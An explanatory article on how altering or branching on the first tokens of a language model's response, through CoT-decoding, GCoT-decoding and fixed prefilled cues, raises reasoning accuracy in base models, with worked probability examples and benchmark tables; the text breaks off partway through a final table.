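# Whether changing the first tokens of a response triggers step-by-step reasoning in language models

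## How a response begins and how its beginning can be changed

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its response from left to right, one small piece of text at a time. Each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written, so the first word or two can strongly affect the rest. Given the same arithmetic problem, a model may write only a wrong number after one opening and work through the problem line by line to the right answer after another. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have studied this effect by deliberately changing the opening. The effect is of interest partly for practical reasons and partly because of a dispute about where reasoning ability comes from. If changing one word can turn a wrong answer into a worked solution, the model apparently had some of the ability already, and later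 training may have added less than it seems to.

### Tokens and how a program picks them

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. Common English words mostly take one token each. Other languages need more, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given any stretch of text, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "So long and thanks for", in the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

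P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A model that has only learned to predict text has no built-in boundary between a question and its answer. It answers questions because answers tend to follow questions in its training data, and experimenters usually prompt it to answer with a layout such as "Q: … A:". Wang and Zhou (2024) note in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* that without this layout, such a model continues writing the question.

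The model supplies only the probabilities. Picking from them is the job of a decoding method, and whoever runs the model can swap one method for another without touching its weights, the numbers that training has set. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" turns up about eight times in a hundred. People who sample often reshape the distribution first. Temperature does this by dividing the model's raw scores u by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

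pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. With T = 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" drops to 0.02. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so k = 2 leaves "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For p = 0.9, these are the three most probable tokens.

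Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because no fixed k in top-k sampling suits every context. A small k cuts off good candidates when hundreds of next tokens are reasonable, and a large k lets in bad ones when only one or two are. In the long passages of prose they studied, searching for the most probable text produced endless loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one.

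Trimming unlikely tokens makes sense for stories and news articles, but less obviously so when the unlikely token is the "We" or "First" that would have begun a worked solution. Greedy decoding never picks such a token, and every setting above except a high temperature makes it rarer or removes it.

Branching avoids this problem by starting one response from each of the k most probable first tokens, however improbable the last of them is. Wang and Zhou's CoT-decoding branches in this way, continues each branch greedily and keeps the answer in which the model is most confident. Prefilling controls the opening more directly, because the experimenter writes it and the model continues from there with its weights unchanged. Not every commercial service allows this kind of control. Anthropic offers prefilling in its programming interface, but some of its Claude models reject the request with an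 error. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Experiments on openings therefore rely on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Written steps and the models that write them

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, refers to the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The usual explanation of why it helps is that the model can use the results it has already written. For example, a model asked for the price of seven tickets at £12 each, less a £5 discount, has to do the whole calculation before its first token if it begins with the answer. If it first writes that seven tickets cost £84, it can use that number and only has to subtract the discount.

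Whether a model writes such steps unprompted depends a good deal on its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that includes all the relevant kinds and has published training data. Olmo 3 Base is a base model, trained only to predict text. Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think both start from it and go through further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Instruct and Think are trained on different data, so Instruct gives short, direct responses, while Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Olmo 3 RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model,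 without the other two stages, so it is the natural model to compare with Base to see what reinforcement learning adds.

The term "base model" can mislead here, because some base models have already been trained on many examples of worked reasoning. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 Base went through mid-training on 100 billion more, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in that mix to prepare the model for the later stages. If such a model reasons after the opening of its response is changed, it does so without reinforcement learning, but it has already seen examples of reasoning in training.

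### Separating the opening from what follows

Write x for the prompt, c for the opening and y for the continuation. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a response into two factors:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the probability that the model opens with c, and the second is the probability of the continuation given c. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 for the chosen opening and does not change the second.

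An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that on some problem a model opens with a bare number 95% of the time and is then right 20% of the time. The other 5% of the time it opens with "We", and is then right 70% of the time. Ordinary sampling scores

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.225

or 22.5%, whereas forcing "We" scores 70%. The model has learned nothing between the two measurements. Ten samples contain a "We" opening only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), so a person could test this model with some care and never once see it reason.

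The decoding settings described above can be run on the same invented numbers, if the bare number counts as one token and the settings act on the first token only:

| How the first token is chosen | Chance of "We" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 20% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 0% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.3% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary sampling | 5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 19% | 29% |
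| Prefilling "We" | 100% | 70% |

The figure for temperature 2 is generous, because in practice a high temperature also scrambles the tokens that come later.

Researchers call the accuracy of a single sampled response pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. They drew n responses to each problem (200 in their case), counted the s correct ones, and worked out the chance that a random choice of k from the n would contain at least one of those:

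pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The reported score is the average over all problems. Codex, a program-writing model, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

A gap like that can be easy to overinterpret, because pass@k credits the model with a right answer that someone else has to pick out. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle that knows the tests choose the sample. A version of Codex with extra training scored 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% when the oracle chose among 100. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, the score was 44.5%.

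Pass@k can also hide the effect of an opening, even one that more than triples the accuracy of a single response. The invented model has a pass@10 of 92%, but a model that always opened with the bare number would still reach 89%, because ten tries at 20% accuracy nearly always include a correct answer. So pass@1 with a forced opening and pass@k without one can give very different impressions of the same model.

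### "Let's think step by step"

Researchers were changing how answers begin before the work on single tokens. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed the sentence "Let's think step by step." directly after "A:", where the model's own answer would otherwise start, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. They then used a second prompt to get the final answer. Until then, researchers had mostly obtained written steps by showing the model a few worked examples. This method was called "zero-shot" because it needed none. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA. Models such as Olmo 3 Think now write their steps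 without any such sentence, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In the baseline, the answer began with a phrase like "The answer is", which leaves little room for written steps. The experiment therefore compared two openings, and part of the gap may exist because the baseline's opening was a bad one.

Kojima and colleagues tried other openings on MultiArith. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Abrakadabra!" 15.5% and "It's a beautiful day." 13.1%. "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as "Let's think step by step." They class "First," with the openings that instruct the model to reason, but it seems to be just a word that often begins a list of steps. The fixed openings that Wang and colleagues study are even less like instructions, and provide "neither a demonstration nor an instruction to reason".

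An opening can also help by giving away part of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, prefilled the first token of the correct answer to factual questions. On questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on which of 16 open models they used. A random token instead lowered accuracy in every model, and in a check on Llama-3.1 a generic answer prefix made no difference. Only someone who already has the answer can supply its first token. An opening such as "We" or "First," that is used on every problem carries no information about any particular answer, so a gain that follows it needs another explanation.

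### Cause, recall and capability

When a model gives better answers after the opening of its response is changed, saying that the new opening made it reason conflates three questions that need different evidence.

Responses that begin with "We" might be right more often only because the model uses that opening more on easy problems, not because the opening causes reasoning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model opens with "We" on 9% of its tries at easy problems and 1% of its tries at hard ones, and that responses with this opening are right 90% of the time on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. If half the problems are easy, 84% of the "We" responses are correct, but forcing "We" on every problem would make only 60% correct. Prefilling removes this distortion because the experimenter sets the same opening for easy and hard problems. The distortion doesn't arise within a single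 problem, because the model computes the same probabilities after "We" whether the model or the experimenter wrote it.

A model that writes correct steps may be generalising, which means solving a problem whose answer and worked solution were not in its training data, or it may be recalling an answer or solution that was. The steps can look the same in both cases. Kojima and colleagues thought memorisation unlikely because accuracy rose in several models and on quite different tasks, but the developers had not published the training data, so this could not be checked. Memorisation is a real concern, and Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments in which the mid-training data contained the test problems and spurious rewards then worked as well as correct ones.

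Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do, and forcing an opening changes the second. When an opening works, it shows that the model's existing weights were enough, given that opening. A failure is much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried, which could mean that the model lacks the ability or that they didn't try the right opening.

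## Branching on the first token in PaLM-2, Mistral and Gemma

The experiments on single first tokens begin with Wang and Zhou, two researchers at Google DeepMind. Until then, people had got models to write out steps by showing them worked examples, telling them to think step by step or training them on worked solutions, so a sceptic could say that people had supplied part of the reasoning. Wang and Zhou asked plain questions, did not change the weights and varied only how the program picks the first token. They concluded that the common belief that models cannot reason without prompting is "an artifact of considering only the greedy path during decoding".

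The experiments used four sizes of PaLM-2, a family of Google models from 2023, and two small open models, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI and Gemma-7B from Google. Most of the tests used the base versions. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the accuracies below don't show how well current models perform.

### One problem, ten openings

In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses priced at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. The correct total is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. Wang and Zhou gave PaLM-2 Large the problem in the plain "Q: … A:" format, and with greedy decoding the model answered "$60.00".

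CoT-decoding also follows the nine next most probable first tokens, which makes ten branches. The paper prints five of them for this problem:

| Rank of first token | Response | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "$60.00" | 0.029 |
| 2 | "60" | 0.058 |
| 3 | "Kylar needs to pay $60 for 16 glasses." | 0.058 |
| 8 | "If Kylar buys 16 glasses, he will pay $60." | 0.032 |
| 10 | A worked solution that begins "We can calculate" and ends at $64 | 0.994 |

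The tenth branch calculates that 16 glasses at $5 each cost $80, then subtracts a $16 discount on eight of them to get $64. The prompt and weights are the same in every branch and nothing after the first token is random, so the difference between the answers $60 and $64 comes entirely from the first token. Starting with a word instead of a number isn't enough to produce step-by-step reasoning, since the third and eighth branches are full sentences but contain no steps.

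The program has to pick a branch without access to the right answer, so it first extracts each response's final answer. For Mistral and Gemma, it takes the last number or the last of the permitted options, such as "even" or "odd". For PaLM-2, it adds "So the answer is" to the end of the response, lets the model complete the phrase, and searches the original response for that completion. On mathematics problems, it drops a branch if there is no match. It also drops responses that are empty, reach the length limit, or end in a question mark, the last because the base models sometimes just repeat the question.

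Answer confidence is then the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the answer:

Δ = (1 / |answer|) · Σₜ [ p(xₜ¹ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − p(xₜ² | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

Here |answer| is the number of tokens in the answer, and xₜ¹ and xₜ² are the most probable and second most probable tokens at position t. As an invented example, suppose the answer "64" takes two tokens. The model gives "6" a probability of 0.90 and the second most probable token 0.05, then gives "4" a probability of 0.97 and the second most probable token 0.01. The gaps are 0.85 and 0.96, so Δ, their average, is 0.905.

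The gap is useful because the top token's probability alone doesn't show how close the runner-up is. A token with a probability of 0.5 is nearly tied with a runner-up at 0.45 but far ahead of one at 0.02. Wang and Zhou also tried the plain probability of the answer tokens, which did only slightly worse. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the gap for further training rather than decoding.

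The simplest version of the method returns the answer of the most confident branch. A second version adds up the confidences of all branches that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. In a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, four branches reach the correct $18, with confidences of 0.994, 0.911, 0.584 and 0.999, which add up to about 3.49. Three branches reach $14, and their confidences add up to only 0.24. A majority vote would also have given $18, but by four to three. Among the five printed branches of the glasses problem, a majority vote gives $60 by four to one, while the sums give $64 by 0.994 to 0.177.

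### What the confidence score picks up

Wang and Zhou also asked PaLM-2 Large whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The greedy response was that he was born in an odd year, with a confidence of 0.117. The fourth-ranked first token led to "1964, an even year", with a confidence of 0.949, and the eighth led to a sentence that also includes 1964, with a confidence of 0.978.

The fifth-ranked branch, "He was born in an even year.", is correct but has a confidence of 0.0. Without the year in the text, "even" is a guess that happens to be right. Once the model has written "1964", hardly anything but "even" can follow. The score therefore seems to measure how strongly the preceding text determines the answer, which often, but not always, goes together with the answer being right.

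In one Mistral-7B example, a wrong branch contains a calculation and has nearly the same confidence as the correct ones. The question is how many apples two people have together if one has 3 and the other has 2 more than that. Two of the ten branches work out the correct answer, 8, with confidences of 0.956 and 0.931. Another branch consists of "3+2=5", which counts only the second person's apples, and its confidence is 0.902.

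### The accuracy gains

On GSM8K, CoT-decoding raised accuracy a good deal in both models for which Wang and Zhou give the full comparison:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| CoT-decoding, most confident branch | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| CoT-decoding, summed confidence | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| "Let's think step by step", greedy | 17.5% | 75.1% |
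| The same prompt, majority vote over ten | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| The same prompt, most confident branch | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| The same prompt, summed confidence | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Branching on the first token let Mistral-7B solve two and a half times as many problems as greedy decoding did. It brought PaLM-2 Large close to its instruction-tuned version, which had trained on many worked solutions and scored 67.8% with greedy decoding. Mistral's accuracy on MultiArith rose from 14.3% to 45.7%. On birth-year questions about 100 celebrities, PaLM-2 Large went from 57%, not much better than guessing, to 95%. With greedy decoding, larger PaLM-2 models did no better on these questions than smaller ones, so their extra knowledge only showed when the response started differently. Wang and Zhou found smaller gains on artificial tasks that need more steps, which bear on whether the models are generalising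 or recalling.

Branching is not clearly an efficient way to get right answers. It takes ten responses per question, and for PaLM-2 Large a single greedy response after "Let's think step by step" does better than all ten branches together. The 63.2% is interesting because the prompt didn't tell the model to reason.

The effect persists after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B went from 31.2% to 38.2% on GSM8K and from 37.8% to 66.5% on MultiArith. In one failure, the model was asked how much a party host must spend on hot dogs. Its greedy response began with $16, then set out numbered steps under the heading "Here's the reasoning", reached $8 and finished by repeating $16. Because the steps came after the answer, they couldn't help the model produce it. The second-ranked opening led to "Let's break down the problem" and then to the correct answer, $12.

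Adding branches generally helped the base models, which means that useful first tokens often rank low. It made less difference to the instruction-tuned models, apparently because tuning had moved the worked solutions into the first few branches.

Wang and Zhou also looked at branching later in the response. In the apples problem, once PaLM-2 Large has written "5" as its first token, choosing a different second token rarely corrects the answer. In the Cage question, by contrast, a response that starts with his name can still branch after "Cage was born in" and continue with "1964, which is an even year". The first position matters so much in arithmetic because a model that tends to answer directly writes its number there, but it doesn't seem to be special otherwise.

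### Why ordinary sampling rarely finds the reasoning

Sampling seldom reaches these branches, although in principle it can reach all of them. Wang and Zhou attribute this to a first-token distribution skewed towards direct answers. Ten samples will usually miss an unlikely first token, whereas branching always includes it if it ranks in the top ten. Majority voting makes the problem worse, because one sample that reaches $64 through reasoning is outvoted by nine that give $60.

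Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 9.9% with greedy decoding. Single samples did worse, scoring 7.5% at a temperature of 0.7, 6.4% with top-p sampling and 4.9% with top-k sampling, probably because sampling stays random after the first token and can spoil a calculation at any step. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole response by keeping the ten most probable partial responses at each step, also did worse than greedy decoding, at 6.7%.

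CoT-decoding differs from a majority vote over samples in three ways. It forces variety in the first token, removes randomness from all the others, and chooses the answer by confidence rather than by counting. The increase from 12.9% to 25.1% combines the effects of all three.

### How much of the gain is selection

One comparison in the paper holds the openings fixed and changes only the choice among them. Wang and Zhou took the same ten branches from PaLM-2 Large for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and for the birth-year questions, and ranked them in three ways:

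| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K, first 100 | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no branching | 44% | 57% |
| Ten branches, highest log-probability | 37% | 55% |
| Ten branches, highest log-probability per token | 51% | 57% |
| Ten branches, highest answer confidence | 72% | 95% |

Branching on the first token and then keeping the most probable response gives worse results than greedy decoding. Each additional token lowers a response's probability, so this ranking favors short, direct answers. Dividing by length removes that penalty and gains 14 points on GSM8K, but almost nothing on the birth-year task, where responses with worked steps are barely longer than the others. Ranking by answer confidence adds another 21 points on GSM8K and 38 on the birth-year task. The best and worst rankings differ by 35 points on GSM8K, even though they choose among responses with the same openings.

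The openings do contribute, since selection can only pick an answer that one of the branches contains. The most confident branch was right on 72 questions and the greedy response on 44, so on at least 28 questions greedy decoding failed and another first token led to the correct answer. Branching puts the right answer among the candidates, but without a good way of choosing between them, the user gets hardly any of the benefit. The headline number therefore doesn't measure how a changed opening affects a single response. Measuring that would require the average accuracy of each branch, which Wang and Zhou don't give.

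The evidence that confidence identifies the branches with reasoning is a hand count. Wang and Zhou read the most confident of the ten branches for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found written steps in 88% of them. They call this an "overwhelmingly high correlation" between confidence and reasoning. The sample is large enough for this purpose, with a sampling uncertainty of roughly 80% to 93%. The larger problem is that they give no count for the other nine branches. The 88% would be less impressive if half of all branches contained steps than if one in ten did. If the 88% and the 72% come from the same run, as seems likely, at least 16 of the chosen responses had steps and a wrong answer.

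The results with "Let's think step by step" fit the idea that the confidence score mainly separates responses that contain reasoning steps from those that don't. With that prompt, most responses from PaLM-2 Large presumably contain steps already, and taking the most confident branch gains only 3.5 points over a single greedy response, while a majority vote gains 10. The pattern is less clear for Mistral-7B, where the two methods perform almost equally well.

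Wang and Zhou report results for ordinary samples taken singly or by majority vote, but not for samples ranked by answer confidence in the same way. Some of the advantage over sampling could therefore come from the ranking.

### GCoT-decoding and open-ended questions

The nearest thing to the missing test comes from *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that extends branching to questions whose answer is not a number or a fixed option. For example, when asked what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common, a model may answer that all three served as president or that each occupied the White House. The two answers are equivalent, but string matching can't detect this, and it is unclear which tokens the confidence formula should average over.

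Even on arithmetic, it matters a lot which tokens are scored as the answer. Luo and colleagues ran ordinary CoT-decoding on GSM8K and MultiArith and changed only how the answer is found. When they scored the model's completion of "So the answer is:" instead of the last number in the response, accuracy often fell most of the way back to that of greedy decoding. This is further evidence that selection among responses contributes much of the gain.

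They had a second complaint, which is that neighbouring first tokens tend to lead to the same mistake. For 100 GSM8K questions on which the first-ranked branch was wrong, they checked how often each lower-ranked branch was right:

| Rank of first token | Correct branches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 44% |

These figures involve no selection among branches, so they are perhaps the best evidence from this line of work that the opening itself matters. A comparison with the greedy response would prove little, because any second attempt at a failed question will sometimes succeed. But the second and tenth branches are both second attempts, and one succeeds more than five times as often as the other. In the glasses problem, similarly, the second-ranked token only drops the dollar sign from "$60.00".

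GCoT-decoding therefore spaces out its first tokens by taking their ranks from the Fibonacci sequence. Ten branches use ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89. In one example, the model has to name the category that three historical conflicts belong to. The branches at ranks 1, 2 and 3 all wrongly answer with some form of "diplomatic initiatives", the branch at rank 5 is wrong in another way, and the branch at rank 8 gives "Historical wars" with a reason and a confidence of 0.81.

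The second addition is backtracking. Starting from the third token of each response, the program looks for the first token that has a probability below 0.2 and is less probable than the tokens on either side of it. It goes back to the token just before that one, tries the two most probable choices there (the first of which is the original) and continues greedily from each. For example, when asked which position the American footballer Von Miller plays, a model starts "Von Miller plays", with a probability of only 0.09 for "plays", and goes on to give the wrong position. The alternative branch gives the correct one, outside linebacker. A branch that starts after the error has formed keeps the error. In this example, backtracking corrects a recalled fact and involves no step-by-step reasoning.

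Finally, the program scores and groups the answers. The score multiplies the confidence gap by a factor for length,

log(1 + r) / max log(1 + r)

where r is the number of tokens the model wrote before the final answer and the maximum runs over all branches. Longer responses thus get a higher score by design. A small language model that turns sentences into vectors then groups answers with similar meanings, and the group with the largest total score wins.

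The method mostly works on open-ended questions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the share of responses containing the reference answer rose from 42.8% with greedy decoding to 54.6% for Gemma-7B, and from 60.6% to 67.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary CoT-decoding with the "So the answer is" extraction scored only 25.7% for Gemma and 40.9% for Llama. There are exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which dropped from 44.4% to 38.9% on a test of what a phrase in a passage refers to.

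Spacing contributes more than backtracking. With Gemma-7B on SQuAD, going back to consecutive ranks lowers the score by 5.7 points, and removing backtracking lowers it by 1.9. Luo and colleagues report that backtracking starts on 28% of questions and corrects 36.5% of those, which would be about a tenth of all questions. Most of these corrections are evidently lost in the final vote or offset by new errors.

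On arithmetic, CoT-decoding, the older method, often still does better than GCoT-decoding. On GSM8K, it scores 21.9% against 18.0% with Mistral-7B and 25.4% against 21.8% with Gemma-7B. On MultiArith with Gemma-7B, it scores 43.8% against 22.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, however, GCoT-decoding scores higher, at 41.7% against 36.3% for CoT-decoding and 17.9% for greedy decoding.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the branches with ordinary samples, keeping the budget of ten responses, the backtracking and the grouping. GSM8K accuracy fell from 18.0% to between 6.2% and 7.8% with Mistral-7B, and from 21.8% to between 7.9% and 9.4% with Gemma-7B. Taken alone, these results seem to show that the branched openings caused the higher accuracy.

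That result is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, however. A plain majority vote over ten samples reaches 16.3% with Mistral-7B and 17.2% with Gemma-7B. Ordinary samples therefore do about twice as well when the program ignores confidence and counts answers, which suggests that the scoring and grouping probably handle them badly, perhaps because a model built to compare sentences can rate two different numbers as similar. The majority vote is a fairer baseline, and CoT-decoding beats it by about 6 points with Mistral-7B and 8 with Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and Zhou had found leads of 12 points with Mistral-7B and nearly 23 with PaLM-2 Large.

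Even this smaller lead reflects both the openings and the ranking. Ranking ordinary samples by the original confidence score, with the last number as the answer, would separate the two effects, but neither group reports doing this. Wang and colleagues later supplied one fixed opening on every problem, which removes the effect of ranking because there are no branches to choose from.

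## Two fixed tokens that make base models reason

Wang and colleagues began with a pattern in the responses of Olmo-3-7B, the smaller of the two Olmo 3 base models they tested. They ran it four times on each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Half of the correct responses started with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of the incorrect ones. After the blank line, the model nearly always wrote "Okay".

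The odd full stop is there because of the prompt, which the Allen Institute for AI wrote for training Olmo 3 RL-Zero. The prompt contains an instruction to solve the problem step by step, then the problem, then a reminder to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:". The reminder has no full stop and nothing marks where the response should begin, so a base model often starts by finishing the sentence. Wang and Zhou asked plain questions, but here even the accuracies without a cue were measured with an explicit instruction to reason.

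The results with prefilling suggest that this pattern isn't only due to the model using the blank line on problems it finds easy. When the model chose the full stop and blank line by itself, it was right 71.6% of the time. When Wang and colleagues forced the same token on every problem, accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 41.5% with no cue.

### Finding a cue without an answer key

Wang and colleagues searched for cues systematically, first listing openings that the model was already fairly likely to produce. They used beam search to find 20 openings of one or two tokens, ranked by average probability over 100 training problems. For Olmo-3-7B, these 20 account for about 86% of the probability of all openings.

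They then sampled 16 responses after each opening on each of 30 training problems and kept the opening after which the final answers agreed most. Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy:

H(p̂_c(· | x)) = −Σₐ p̂_c(a | x) · log₂ p̂_c(a | x)

Here p̂_c(a | x) is the share of the 16 responses to problem x that end in answer a when the response opens with c. If all 16 responses agree, the entropy is 0 bits. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and 16 different answers give 4 bits. The selected cue c* has the lowest average entropy over the set D of 30 problems:

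c* = argmin_c (1 / |D|) · Σₓ H(p̂_c(· | x))

No step uses the correct answers. Agreement among answers can substitute for accuracy because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong solutions tend to reach different ones.

For Olmo-3-7B, the selected cue was the full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", which gave an average entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits without a cue. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base got a prompt that asks for the final answer in a box and ends in "Solution:". Its selected cue was "Alright,", which gave 0.41 bits, compared with 0.87 without a cue. Each model then got its selected cue on every problem in every benchmark.

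Agreement can mislead because the formula treats a missing answer as another possible answer, so a model that reliably fails to answer looks consistent. Wang and colleagues planned to discard any opening that raised the rate of missing answers by more than 10 percentage points, but none did. A single line break followed by "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of Olmo-3-7B's 20 openings, yet the model scored only 6.3% on MATH-500 with it.

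In a wider check of 500 two-token openings, the selected cue ranked eighth with a score of 77.3%, compared with 78.4% for the best. The seven openings that scored higher were all variants of "Alright" or consisted of formatting tokens.

### Accuracy with and without the cue

In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two thirds of a school. When the response opens with "Answer", Olmo-3-7B gives 1002 and stops after five tokens. With the cue, it works through the fractions for 335 tokens and reaches the correct total, 1251.

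The table gives the average accuracy over 32 sampled responses per problem, with a limit of 31,744 tokens per response. The columns marked "RL" show versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and HumanEval is the set of programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With cue | RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With cue | RL |
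|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

Two tokens nearly double Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on most of these tests, but they don't always match reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the second-hardest set for the uncued model after AIME 2025, the cue adds 11 points and reinforcement learning adds 23. The GSM8K comparison makes the cue look better than it is relative to reinforcement learning. The trained model scores lower on GSM8K than on MATH-500, even though GSM8K's problems are easier, probably because it loses many points by not finishing or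 not stating its answer in the expected form.

Qwen3-14B with the cue scores within four points of its trained version on all the mathematics sets. The trained version is a relatively undemanding baseline, because Wang and colleagues trained it themselves in a fairly short run of 300 steps on 7,500 problems.

The opening that works differs from model to model and doesn't have to sound thoughtful. For Olmo-3-32B with the "Solution:" prompt, a blank line alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 46.0% to 91.5%. For Qwen3-4B-Base with the same prompt, "To determine" raised it from 54.9% to 71.5%. With the other prompt, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B went from 19.3% to 50.6% when its response began with a blank line and "The".

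The search used only mathematics problems, so the programming results show how well the cues transfer to another kind of task. The cues helped both Olmo models, but with the "Solution:" prompt they lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both Qwen models. The Qwen models gained 4 and 7 points with the other prompt and different cues. SmolLM3 gained only 5 points from "The", but "Okay" raised its HumanEval accuracy from 17.2% to 45.8%. The search missed "Okay" because it proposes only openings that are already likely.

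A separate group found a smaller effect on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) started Qwen3-4B-Base's responses with "Alright" on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, compared with 19.3% for the version trained by reinforcement learning, so one token recovered 35% of the gain from that training. With the longer opening "Alright, I", accuracy was 11.6%. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, so the difference between the two openings could be noise, but the rise to 13.2% is less likely to be. Zhang and colleagues took "Alright" from the trained model's usual first words and did not search for the best cue, so another opening might have recovered more.

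### Random tokens, longer responses and voting

Wang and colleagues tested whether any unusual opening would help by prefilling Olmo-3-7B's responses with random tokens. Five random pairs of tokens scored between 27.0% and 42.3% on MATH-500, compared with 41.5% for no cue. These controls used four responses per problem, so the baselines differ slightly from those in the table above. Five more openings, each made of the full stop and blank line plus one random token, scored between 33.3% and 47.1%. The full stop and blank line score 76.6% when the model chooses the next token itself, so adding one random token removes most of the gain.

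The cue also makes responses longer, which gives the model more room to calculate. The median length rises from 740 to 1,488 tokens, and the average from about 4,800 to 6,700. The averages are much higher than the medians mostly because 12% to 16% of responses run on until they hit the limit.

Length alone doesn't explain the gain. All ten random openings also lengthened the responses, and some of the 20 openings from the search produced responses twice as long as the cue's but had lower accuracy than using no cue. A blank line followed by "To" halved the median length to 368 tokens and still raised accuracy to 56.7%.

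Wang and colleagues also cut off all responses at the same token limit and counted an answer only if it appeared before the cutoff. The base model was more accurate with the cue than without it at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. With the cue, it reached the trained model's accuracy using about half as many tokens.

Someone who doesn't know the cue could instead sample several responses and take a majority vote. The table shows how many uncued responses this takes to match a single cued one on MATH-500:

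| Model | Uncued responses needed | Tokens compared with one cued response |
|---|---|---|
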